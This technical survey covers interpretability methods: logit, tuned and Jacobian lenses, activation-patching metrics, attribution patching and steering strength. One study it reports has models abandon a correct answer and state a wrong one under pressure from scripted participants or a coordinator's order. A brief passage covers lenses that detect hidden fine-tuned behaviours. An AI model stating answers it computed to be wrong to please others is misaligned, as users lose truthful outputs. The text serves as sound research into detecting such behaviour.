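The tuned lens learns how activations correlate with the final logits, whereas the J-lens measures how changing them would affect those logits. Suppose the later layers compute a token's logit as $2a$, where $a$ is one entry of $h_\ell$, and don't use another entry, $a'$, that equals $a$ in every training text. A tuned lens could match this logit perfectly with $2a$, $2a'$ or $a + a'$. The J-lens gives weight only to $a$, because the logit's derivative is 2 with respect to $a$ and 0 with respect to $a'$.

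The J-lens is not an estimate of the final vector, even in a single context. Near a reference activation $h_0$, the first-order approximation is

$$h_L(h) \approx h_L(h_0) + J\,(h - h_0),$$

and the lens keeps only $Jh$. The dropped part, $h_L(h_0) - Jh_0$, may contain much of what determines the next token. This is probably one reason why the J-lens predicts so badly. In the tests by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, its distribution was further from the model's real one than even the logit lens's through most of the network, while the tuned lens came closest at every depth.

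The tuned lens's good predictions can also be misleading. In the first third of the model, its learned matrix was nearly the identity, and it outperformed the logit lens only because of the constant $c_\ell$. This constant is the same for every text, so the better predictions at those layers contain almost no information about the text the model is processing.

### Ranks, logits and probabilities

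A softmax can convert the logits from the logit lens or J-lens into probabilities, but these need careful interpretation because training sets the scale of the logits only at the last layer. At a middle layer, the normalisation fixes the length of the vector, but training doesn't determine how far apart the resulting logits should be.

Suppose a lens gives "is" a logit of 20, "Texas" 12, "Austin" 11, and 50,000 other tokens 0. The softmax gives "is" a probability of 0.999 and "Texas" only 0.0003, although "Texas" ranks second. Halving the logits, which is equivalent to a temperature of 2, lowers "is" to 0.30 and raises "Texas" to 0.006 without reordering the tokens.

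Ranks and centred logits are therefore safer to read. Centred logits also preserve the gaps between tokens, but their scale can vary from one layer to the next, so a centred logit of 8 at layer 10 needn't mean the same as 8 at layer 20. Ranks are easier to compare across layers, though they depend on how many other tokens happen to have slightly higher scores. (The tuned lens is a partial exception, because its training does calibrate its probabilities as estimates of the final prediction.)

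Interpreting a high rank also requires a baseline, because a lens may favour certain tokens whatever the text is. One can compare the rank of "Texas" with that of another state's name, or with its own rank on texts unrelated to Texas.

### Prompts with an unstated step

To compare the lenses, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues collected prompts that require a concept the model never writes down. In one example, the answer is "red" and the unstated step is Mars. They applied the lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and numbered its layers from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway through.

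The top J-lens token was first "color", then "Mars" and finally "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens already ranked "red" first at layer 38 and kept it first in later layers, though "Mars" appeared lower in its list at some layers.

The comparison was repeated on six sets of prompts, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhyming verse and text with spelling mistakes. A lens scored well if the unstated word was among its top tokens at any layer. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored lowest. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the two-step questions, and larger on the other four. The tuned lens found almost nothing when the next token was a full stop or a line break.

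This confirms that the tuned lens is the wrong tool for finding intermediate steps. That shouldn't count as an error, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the output and the test counts only words that aren't the output. The logit lens needs no fitting and still captured much of what the J-lens did. The J-lens can be fitted with little data, since an average over only ten text samples was enough to beat both alternatives.

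### Which layers the Jacobian lens can read

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readout was most meaningful between about layers 38 and 92. Before that range, the top tokens were mostly noise. Within it, the same words tended to stay at the top over several neighbouring positions, which suggests that they describe a topic or task more than a single token. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the set of activations formed by combining a few J-lens directions the J-space, and argue that it works as a shared workspace for reasoning in the middle range.

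Most of the measurements behind this range use the J-lens itself, so the early noise could be a failure of the lens. In one experiment that avoided this problem, the researchers replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something in the model seems to change at that depth, but a better lens might still be able to read something in the earlier layers.

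The range may not hold for other models. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested the small open model Gemma-3-4B-it on questions like "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the J-lens had the correct state among its top five words from layer 7 of 34, a fifth of the way through the model, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22 (both medians over 25 questions). A wrong state never entered the top five of either lens.

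The lens's target layer also matters. For Sonnet 4.5, the default J-lens takes derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output, since including the last layer sometimes added noise. The choice had a larger effect in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which examined models that run the same layers several times. A lens aimed at the final state gave unusable readouts, so the paper fitted a family of lenses with other targets.

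### Swapping one word for another

A readable word is only a hypothesis about the computation. To test it, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues exchanged two words inside the model. They wrote the activation as

$$h = \alpha\, v_{\text{spider}} + \beta\, v_{\text{ant}} + r,$$

where $r$ is orthogonal to both directions, then swapped $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and let the model continue. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

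On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate word in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along directions from the logit lens or tuned lens succeeded much less often.

The "ant" direction might contain some of the direction for "6". The swap would then change the answer directly and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers' own directions. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests the answer didn't exist yet when the intermediate word mattered.

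Removing a J-lens direction also changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the corresponding direction of another lens. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output. Removing one should therefore have a large effect even if the model doesn't use the concept for reasoning.

A more demanding test used directions found without the lens. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged the activations from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a combination of 25 J-lens directions, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, against 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers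 held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values in later layers, so most of the vector's influence on the answer came from its small J-lens part.

Zahedi and colleagues repeated the swaps on Gemma-3-4B-it. Replacing the U.S. state at the city's token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, about as often as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other city. The success rate was 98% for cities outside the United States. With the logit lens's directions, the rates were 38% and 25%. The swaps inserted the new word at four times the old word's strength, so the rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

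The logit lens did better than the J-lens at setting the next token directly. Zahedi and colleagues scaled a word's direction to the length of the activation at the last position, then added it to that activation. With the logit lens's direction, at least 90% of the words became the top prediction from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task, compared with layers 22 to 30 for the J-lens's direction.

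A word's unembedding row and its J-lens direction were nearly perpendicular at layer 8 (cosine similarity 0.06), but their similarity reached 0.79 near the final layer. A vector along the unembedding row can pass through the residual stream to the output almost unchanged, while the J-lens direction depends on later layers to process it. "The direction for Tokyo" is therefore ambiguous at a middle layer unless one also specifies the effect it should have.

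### A pre-registered comparison

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested the lenses on four open models and fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. A model first answered a question, such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou tested whether the unstated country, Spain, was still readable when the model gave in and named the wrong capital.

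The researchers measured how often the original country or other intermediate name was among the top 100 tokens, minus the same figure for an unrelated name:

| Model | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.00 |

For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou had chosen layers where the J-lens beat the logit lens on development questions, so for these two models the test shows only that the advantage persisted after the model gave in. Gemma provides the fairest test because they chose its layers by a rule that did not involve the logit lens, and they had predicted that the lenses would not differ.

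The size of the advantage depends heavily on the cut-off. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the J-lens figure fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, the J-lens kept its advantage for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, but lost it for Qwen3.6-27B, and the logit lens was slightly ahead for Gemma. In the latter two models, both lenses ranked the original name above the unrelated one, and the J-lens mainly moved it into the top 100. That helps someone reading lists of top tokens, but it doesn't mean the logit lens had lost the information.

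### One token per direction

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If the tokenizer splits "blackmail", the lens can show it only as the fragment "black", and a concept with no short name may not appear. The output is also just a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all be near the top without any indication of how the model relates them.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to avoid the first problem with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that lead up to the word, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for the directions in which activations vary most. The lens worked equally well for words of one to four tokens. When the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one changed its answer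 from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, which makes sense because both rely on correlations with what comes next.

Even with a larger vocabulary, most of the activation would remain undecoded. About 25 J-lens directions were typically active at once, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could. The rest presumably includes grammar, bookkeeping and other information that the model uses but doesn't need to express as words.

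### Averages and small changes

Averaging over contexts preserves a direction's consistent effects. If a direction promotes "animal" in half of all contexts and "baseball" in the other half, the averaged matrix gives each word half its effect. Context-specific effects with opposite signs cancel. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes this with a model in which each context's derivatives combine shared and context-specific directions. The average favours directions that have similar effects across contexts and positions and that grow through the layers, although this bias can be weak near the output.

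Zahedi and colleagues found what looks like a drawback of averaging. When the model had to give the opposite or the French translation of a word, J-lens swaps succeeded at most 7% of the time. Copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new word succeeded 80% to 88% of the time, so the activations clearly contained the words. Yet at layer 4 the J-lens ranked them only about 200th at their own positions. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse, while country names, which have one main meaning, ranked first or second from layer 1. This correlation fits the averaging explanation but doesn't prove it, since words with many senses also differ from names in other ways.

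Two refinements are meant to reduce noise in the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the largest derivatives connect nearby positions or involve a few particular positions, and proposes leaving all other pairs of positions out of the average. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, averages separately over eight clusters of similar activations and combines the eight matrices using weights fitted on questions whose intermediate step is known.

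Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the J++-lens with the older lenses on models with a hidden behaviour, such as a habit of bringing up a particular topic. They took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights and checked how highly each lens ranked a word for the behaviour. The J-lens improved on the logit lens's typical rank within layers in 10 of 12 settings, but it also promoted the same unrelated tokens at many layers, so the combined ranking rarely improved. The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings. The J++-lens also calculates the derivatives differently, so the clusters may not explain all of the improvement.

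Derivatives describe only small changes, and averaging them doesn't remove this limit. An attention head weights positions with its own softmax, which saturates just like the one at the output. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one position, the derivative of its attention weights is almost zero, though a large enough change could shift the weight to another position entirely. This may not matter much in Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ignored the effect on attention patterns, the lens worked about as well, and its directions sometimes had more influence on the output.

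### Readable but not used

A word can be readable from a model's activations in two tasks but affect the output in only one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages that never name their language. "Spanish" was near the top of the J-lens readout whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to "French" and the named author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it evidently had another way of keeping track of which language to write.

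In Gemma-3-4B-it, the effect of the exchange depended on the token position. "Texas" also became readable at the last token of the Dallas question, shortly before "Austin". Exchanging it for "California" there produced California's capital at most 8% of the time, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of the state at the city's token.

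That is the most likely reading, but a failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model could use the state at the last token along a direction that the lens misses. Ni and Zou had the same difficulty. Adding the J-lens direction for the original country or city restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated name. It had no effect in Gemma, although the name was about as readable there as in Qwen3.6-27B. They note that adding one direction at one position may not match how Gemma uses the information.

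Conclusions are even less certain when a lens does not show a word. In another of Ni and Zou's tests, a coordinator ordered the model to state a particular wrong answer regardless of its own answer. When the models answered alone, the readout for the original name was between 0.48 and 0.79. Under the order, it fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other three models, although they had been given no reason to think the original answer was wrong. A model that has been told what to say may not compute its own answer, or may represent it in a form that the lens can't read.

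## Choosing a measure for intervention experiments

If a swap changes the answer from "8" to "6", it has clearly worked. But most interventions on a single head or layer move the prediction only part of the way, so the researcher has to measure how far it moved. The choice of measure can determine which parts of a model look important.

### Activation patching

The most common experiment of this kind is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard version, which takes three runs of the same model:

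1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If "Paris" is more likely in the third run than in the second, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer. Repeating the third run for every head or layer shows which ones carry such information. This misses components that handle what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a place.

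Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for patching a clean activation into the corrupted run, and "noising" for patching a corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary. If the answer requires two components together, restoring only one does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, while corrupting only one does nothing. So a score of zero in one direction doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, whatever the measure.

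### Four patches and seven measures

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The vocabulary has four tokens. In the corrupted run their logits are 1 for "Mary", 4 for "John", 3 for "the" and 0 for "it". In the clean run "Mary" has 4 and "John" has 1, and the other two are unchanged. The last four columns show how much each of four possible patches changes each measure in the corrupted run:

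| Measure | Corrupted run | Clean run | "Mary" +2 | Both names +2 | "John" −2 | "Mary" −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 1 | 4 | +2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | −3 | 3 | +2 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −3.36 | −0.36 | +1.80 | +0.26 | +0.92 | −1.97 |
| Log-odds of "Mary" against all others | −3.33 | 0.83 | +2.00 | +0.28 | +0.98 | −2.00 |
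| Probability of "Mary" | 0.035 | 0.696 | +0.175 | +0.011 | +0.052 | −0.030 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 1.99 | 0 | −1.19 | +0.27 | −0.85 | +1.36 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit difference doesn't change when a patch raises the logits of both names equally. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, because a component with that effect shouldn't be counted as part of the circuit that chooses between Mary and John.

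However, the logit difference is the same for the patch that raises "Mary" and the patch that lowers "John", although after the second one the most likely token is "the". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this measure can produce false positives. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower that answer's logit and look like a partial repair. Researchers often divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which is 6 here. A patch so destructive that all four logits become equal would then score 0.5, while the patch that raises "Mary" by 2 scores 0.33. Looking at the two answers separately as well helps catch such cases.

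The logit of "Mary" alone doesn't have this problem, but it includes the arbitrary constant that all logits share. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, it still tends to work in practice, especially when the logits are centred.

Log-probability and log-odds are almost equal here because "Mary" is unlikely. Both depend on the logits of all other tokens, so neither controls for the probability the model assigns to the next token being a name.

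The KL divergence covers all four tokens, and in this example it increases for the patch that raises both names, because that patch makes "John" even more dominant. But it only measures how far apart two distributions are, so you can't tell from it alone whether a patch changed the right answer, the wrong one or something unrelated.

Accuracy doesn't change for any of the four patches. When many components each contribute a little, the measured effect on accuracy can be zero for all of them, or it can be attributed entirely to the one that happens to raise the correct answer above the others. In Heimersheim and Nanda's experiment with the Eiffel Tower, the rank of the correct answer changed sharply near layer 15 and showed no effect elsewhere. They recommend continuous measures for exploring a model, but consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether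 the model still gets the answer right.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues proposed the influential hypothesis that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its middle MLP layers while it processes the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the evidence for this token position depends on the measure. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, they patched the MLP outputs at every token position, five adjacent layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the result by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token appears more important.

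They corrupted the prompts either by replacing the subject with a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, or by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last token stands out clearly by probability but is only slightly ahead by logit difference. When random noise is used instead, the last token falls behind the middle tokens by logit difference.

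The curvature of the softmax could produce a gap of this size. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are −4 in the corrupted run. At one token position, patching a single layer raises them by 4 and the other layers do nothing. At another position, each of four layers raises them by 1. On the log-odds scale both positions have a total effect of 4. But the single large patch raises the probability by 0.48, and the four small ones raise it by 0.03 each, or 0.12 in total. Probability therefore favours a position whose effects are concentrated in a few layers by a factor of about 4. If this is the cause, the probabilities aren't wrong, but they measure concentration as much as total effect. (Averaging over prompts may add to the gap. GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of these prompts correctly, and where it doesn't know the answer, even a perfect repair can't raise the probability much.)

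So the ratios don't refute the hypothesis, but they show that the claim "the last subject token matters four times as much" depends on the measure as well as the model.

### Components that lower the right answer

Probability also can't fall below zero. Some components lower the logit of the correct answer, such as the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. If the corrupted prompt has already brought the answer's probability close to zero, restoring such a component can't reduce it much further. In the table above, lowering the logit of "Mary" by 2 changes its probability by only 0.030, about a sixth of the effect of raising it by 2.

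Zhang and Nanda encountered this problem when they patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The original answer had an average probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, which swapped one name for the other. A head that lowers the answer's probability had to reduce it to about 0.003 to be detected. One of the negative name movers reduced it by 0.022, nearly three quarters of the total, and still wasn't detected. Both negative name movers were detected when the measure was the logit difference or the KL divergence.

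When the prompt was corrupted with random noise, the answer still had a probability of 0.13, and both probability and logit difference detected the two heads. When three unrelated names replaced all the names in the prompt, the answer's probability was 0.0005, and only logit difference detected the heads.

Noising doesn't solve the problem if the model is confident. Removing a negative head's influence from the clean run raises the answer's probability, but a probability that starts at 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02.

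Even a good measure can miss important heads if the corrupted prompt is poorly chosen. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the repeated name, neither probability nor logit difference detected more than one of the three ordinary name movers, the heads that supply the answer. Almost every combination of methods found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

### Log-odds against all other tokens

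A logit difference requires a particular wrong answer, and sometimes there isn't a natural one. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instructed the chat version of Llama 2 to complete a fact truthfully in a single word, but forbade the correct word, such as "California". On average, this cut the odds of the correct answer by a factor of more than 1,000. The paper investigated which components suppress the correct word, regardless of what the model outputs instead.

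Their measure was the change in the correct answer's log-odds against all other tokens. They compare a rise in probability from 99% to 99.9999% on three scales:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 |
| Log-probability | 0.01 |
| Log-odds | 9.22 |

If the other logits stay the same, the answer's logit has to rise by 9.22 to produce this change, so a component that causes it has a large effect that the probability and log-probability barely show. A fall from 1% to 0.0001% is equally large in log-odds. The log-probability also shows this fall clearly, but the probability drops by less than one percentage point.

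Wang and colleagues split the last residual vector of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components. They ran the model with an instruction that forbade an irrelevant word and again with one that forbade the correct answer. They then replaced components from the first run with those from the second, without recomputing later layers. Replacing only the 35 most important components suppressed the answer as strongly as the real instruction did.

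They also checked whether the effects add up, as they would if each component supplied independent evidence. With a few components, the sum of the separate effects was close to the joint effect, especially in the larger models. With many components, the joint effect was larger than the sum. Some of this difference could come from the measure, because log-odds against all other tokens are not linear in the logits. Suppose the answer has two rivals, with logits 0 and 2. A patch that raises the first rival's logit to 2 lowers the answer's log-odds by 0.57. If a second patch raises the same logit by another 2, the total drop is 2.00, compared with 1.14 if the effects were additive. The final normalisation is another possible cause.

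An adversarial example from the same work shows how the choice of scale affects a claim of repair. The model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3% of the time when the forbidden word was "floor". Adding the words "from California" to the description of the assistant made the suppressing heads wrongly suppress "California", and the figure fell to 17.7%. Restoring the top three of these heads and four MLP layers raised it to 94.3%, which Wang and colleagues describe as a nearly full reversal. The remaining damage is 2.5% when measured in probability and 9% when measured in log-odds, which went from 3.26 to −1.54 and back up to 2.81. Both figures are correct, but the first is more relevant to a reader interested in the model's answers.

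### What a logit difference leaves out

When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. They argue that a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but not to a probability, because its effect on a probability depends on what the other components have written. This is a good argument for using the logit difference to study mechanisms, but there are three reasons not to use it alone.

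The logit difference ignores every token except the two being compared. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied how models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D, the middle layers of two models first favoured A, B, C and D, and only later layers switched to the letters in the prompt. Tracking only the differences among Q, Z, R and X would have missed this, because those differences don't include the logits for A, B, C and D.

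A logit difference can also change a lot while the model's behaviour stays the same. With only two tokens, raising the difference from 5 to 10 raises the favoured token's probability from 0.993 to 0.99995, so the model would produce that token almost every time in either case. And if both tokens have a probability of one in a million, even reversing their order has no practical effect.

The third problem is that many questions have more than one right answer. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logit difference depends on the wrong answer chosen for comparison, a comparison that may not mean much when several completions are plausible. The paper uses the log-probability of the correct token instead.

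Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, chose either a logit difference or a probability difference for each of twelve tasks. Their method ranks a model's components without corrupted prompts, but it still requires a measure of success. One task asks the model to complete "The plan lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17", where any two digits from 61 to 99 are right. No single pair of tokens represents this task, but a probability difference can if it subtracts the total probability of the wrong answers from the total for the right ones. This difference doesn't change when probability moves from one right answer to another, such as from "75" to "80".

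Their tests of grammatical agreement include both situations. The simple version measures the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". The broader version adds up the probabilities of verbs from a list of about 1,100 singular and plural pairs. A patch that raised "is" but lowered every other singular verb could score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

A probability difference saturates, just as a single probability does. When this matters, experimenters can instead use the log-odds of the whole set of right answers, though these are not linear in the activations either, as the earlier discussion of synonyms showed.

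Wiegreffe and colleagues reported both logits and probabilities in their patching experiments. They took a question whose correct option was labelled A and replaced the last token's activation with the one from a version where the correct option was labelled B. In Olmo 7B Instruct, this changed the answer at layer 24 of 32. Logits let them see components that push an option down. After the softmax, these may be indistinguishable from components that do nothing. Probabilities showed how the letters ranked against the whole vocabulary, made models with different logit scales comparable, and distinguished a rise in one letter's logit from a rise in all tokens' logits. Centred logits and log-probabilities also make this last distinction, because they remove any shift common to all tokens.

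### Estimating the effects with gradients

Patching needs one run per component, and there can be a huge number of components. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let $n$ be a component's activation and $M$ the measure. The estimated effect of putting the corrupted activation into the clean run is

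$$\hat I(n) = (n_{\text{corrupt}} - n_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial n},$$

with the derivative taken in the clean run. Two ordinary runs provide the activations, and one backward pass provides the derivatives for every component at once.

Attribution patching assumes that the derivative stays the same between the two activations, so its estimate fails where a curve is flat at the starting point and steep further on. The output softmax produces curves of this shape. With respect to the log-odds of the correct token, its probability $p$ has slope $p(1-p)$ and its log-probability has slope $1-p$. On a single prompt, these factors are the same for every component, so attribution patching ranks the components identically whether the measure is probability, log-probability or log-odds. The choice matters when the estimates are averaged over prompts. With log-probability, a prompt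 where $p = 0.5$ counts 250 times as much as one where $p = 0.998$, for the same effect on the log-odds.

KL divergence from the clean run is at its minimum, zero, in the clean run. Its derivative there is therefore zero, so the plain gradient-based estimate is zero for every component.

### Saturation inside attention

The softmax inside attention causes a different problem because its effect varies between components. An attention head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of a query vector at the current position and a key vector at the earlier one. A softmax turns these scores into weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each position.

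Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions and the first one's score is 6 higher, so its weight is 0.998. Patching its key lowers the score by 8, and the weight drops to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.02, about 45 times too small. A key that largely determines the head's attention would appear to have almost no effect. Using the logit difference as the measure doesn't help, because the softmax that flattens the curve is inside the attention head. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys with large true effects and low estimates, often when patching changed the attention weights a lot.

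Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Save the queries from the corrupted run and the keys from the clean run.
2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights $a_{\text{patched}}$ that a real patch would produce.
3. Subtract the clean weights and multiply by the derivative of the measure with respect to the weights:

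$$\hat I(n) = (a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

In the example, the estimate now uses the true change of −0.88. The same method works for a key, but a key affects the weights at every later position, so the calculation sums the changes over all of them. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs. In Pythia-12B, the correction recovered many of the queries and keys that the original estimate had missed, but it still treats the part of the model after the attention weights as linear.

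AtP\* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is 4 and its effect through later layers is −3.5. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −4, the estimated total is 0 instead of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. This helped with a few badly underestimated neurons on single prompts, but it helped less over many prompts because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

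The estimates are meant to narrow down which components to patch. A researcher then patches the highest-ranked ones, which exposes any that the gradient overestimated. An important component with a low estimate is never patched, so both corrections focus on missed components.

Zhang and colleagues describe another remedy, integrated gradients, which averages the derivative at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the two-position example, the average slope is 0.11, and multiplying it by the change in score gives the correct result. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable, since its derivative is zero only at the clean input. Zhang and colleagues note that the KL version can still omit components that work against the right answer. KL divergence detected both negative name movers in Zhang and Nanda's experiments, but those experiments used real patches instead of gradients.

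### Which measure for which question

The logit difference is the best measure for finding components that favour one answer over a specific rival, provided the researcher also checks the two answers' log-probabilities to rule out general damage. If there is no natural rival, the researcher can instead use the log-odds of the answer against all other tokens. These log-odds also respond to changes among unrelated tokens, so a component that makes names more likely in general will raise the log-odds of "Mary" even if it doesn't favour "Mary" over "John".

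KL divergence is more suitable for testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's predictions as a whole, because it includes every token. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may match the full model's logit difference exactly, even though it leaves out much of the mechanism.

Probability and accuracy suit questions about what the model will write, such as whether a patch stops it from giving a wrong answer. If several answers are right, the probability to measure is their sum. Computing another measure takes very little computation once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several for every patch.

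## How output probabilities respond to steering strength

Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations has no visible effect when the vector is weak, but turns the output into nonsense when it is very strong. The softmax alone explains much of what happens between these extremes, even when the logits change linearly with steering strength.

### A linear push after the softmax

Suppose that steering with strength $a$ adds $a\,M(y)$ to the logit of each token $y$, where $M(y)$ is a fixed number. This is what happens when someone adds $a$ times a vector $v$ to the last residual vector and holds the normalisation scale fixed, in which case $M(y) = \tilde u_y\cdot v/\sigma(h)$. The probabilities become

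$$p_y(a) = \frac{p_y(0)\,e^{a M(y)}}{\sum_k p_k(0)\,e^{a M(k)}} .$$

Steering thus multiplies each original probability by $e^{aM(y)}$, and the denominator rescales the results to sum to 1. As with any small change in the logits, a token's probability rises only if its logit gains more than the current average:

$$\frac{d}{da}\log p_y(a) = M(y) - \bar M(a),\qquad \bar M(a) = \sum_k p_k(a)\,M(k).$$

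Steering moves probability towards tokens with larger $M$, so this average keeps rising, at a rate equal to the variance of $M$. Once it has passed a token's $M$, that token's probability falls at every higher strength. For three tokens with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2:

| Strength $a$ | Token with $M=0$ | Token with $M=1$ | Token with $M=2$ | Average $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
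| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 2.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

The middle token's probability peaks at about 0.32 near $a = 2.25$, where the average reaches 1, and then falls. No logit changes direction at that point, and the middle token's logit rises by exactly 1 relative to the first token's for each unit of strength across the whole range. A researcher who tracked only the middle token's probability could wrongly conclude that strong steering reverses the vector's effect.

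A token's log-odds against all other tokens can also be nonlinear in steering strength here. The third token's log-odds rise by 1.91 per unit of strength at first but by only about 1 at high strengths, because the most probable alternative changes from the first token to the middle token.

### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the consequences for a common type of steering vector, the difference of means. This is the average activation over texts that express a concept minus the average over texts that don't. To get exact results, they replaced the transformer with a much simpler model that assigns each context a freely chosen vector and maps it linearly to the logits, with no layers or normalisation in between.

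The data are simple too. Each concept is a separate group of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one group. A next token has the same probability after every context from its own concept, and a lower probability, also constant, after every other context. The model reproduces these probabilities exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of tokens.

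In this model, apart from a constant shared by all tokens, a unit of steering adds to the logit of $y$

$$M(y) = \underset{\text{texts with the concept}}{\text{average}}\log p(y\mid c)\;-\underset{\text{texts without it}}{\text{average}}\log p(y\mid c).$$

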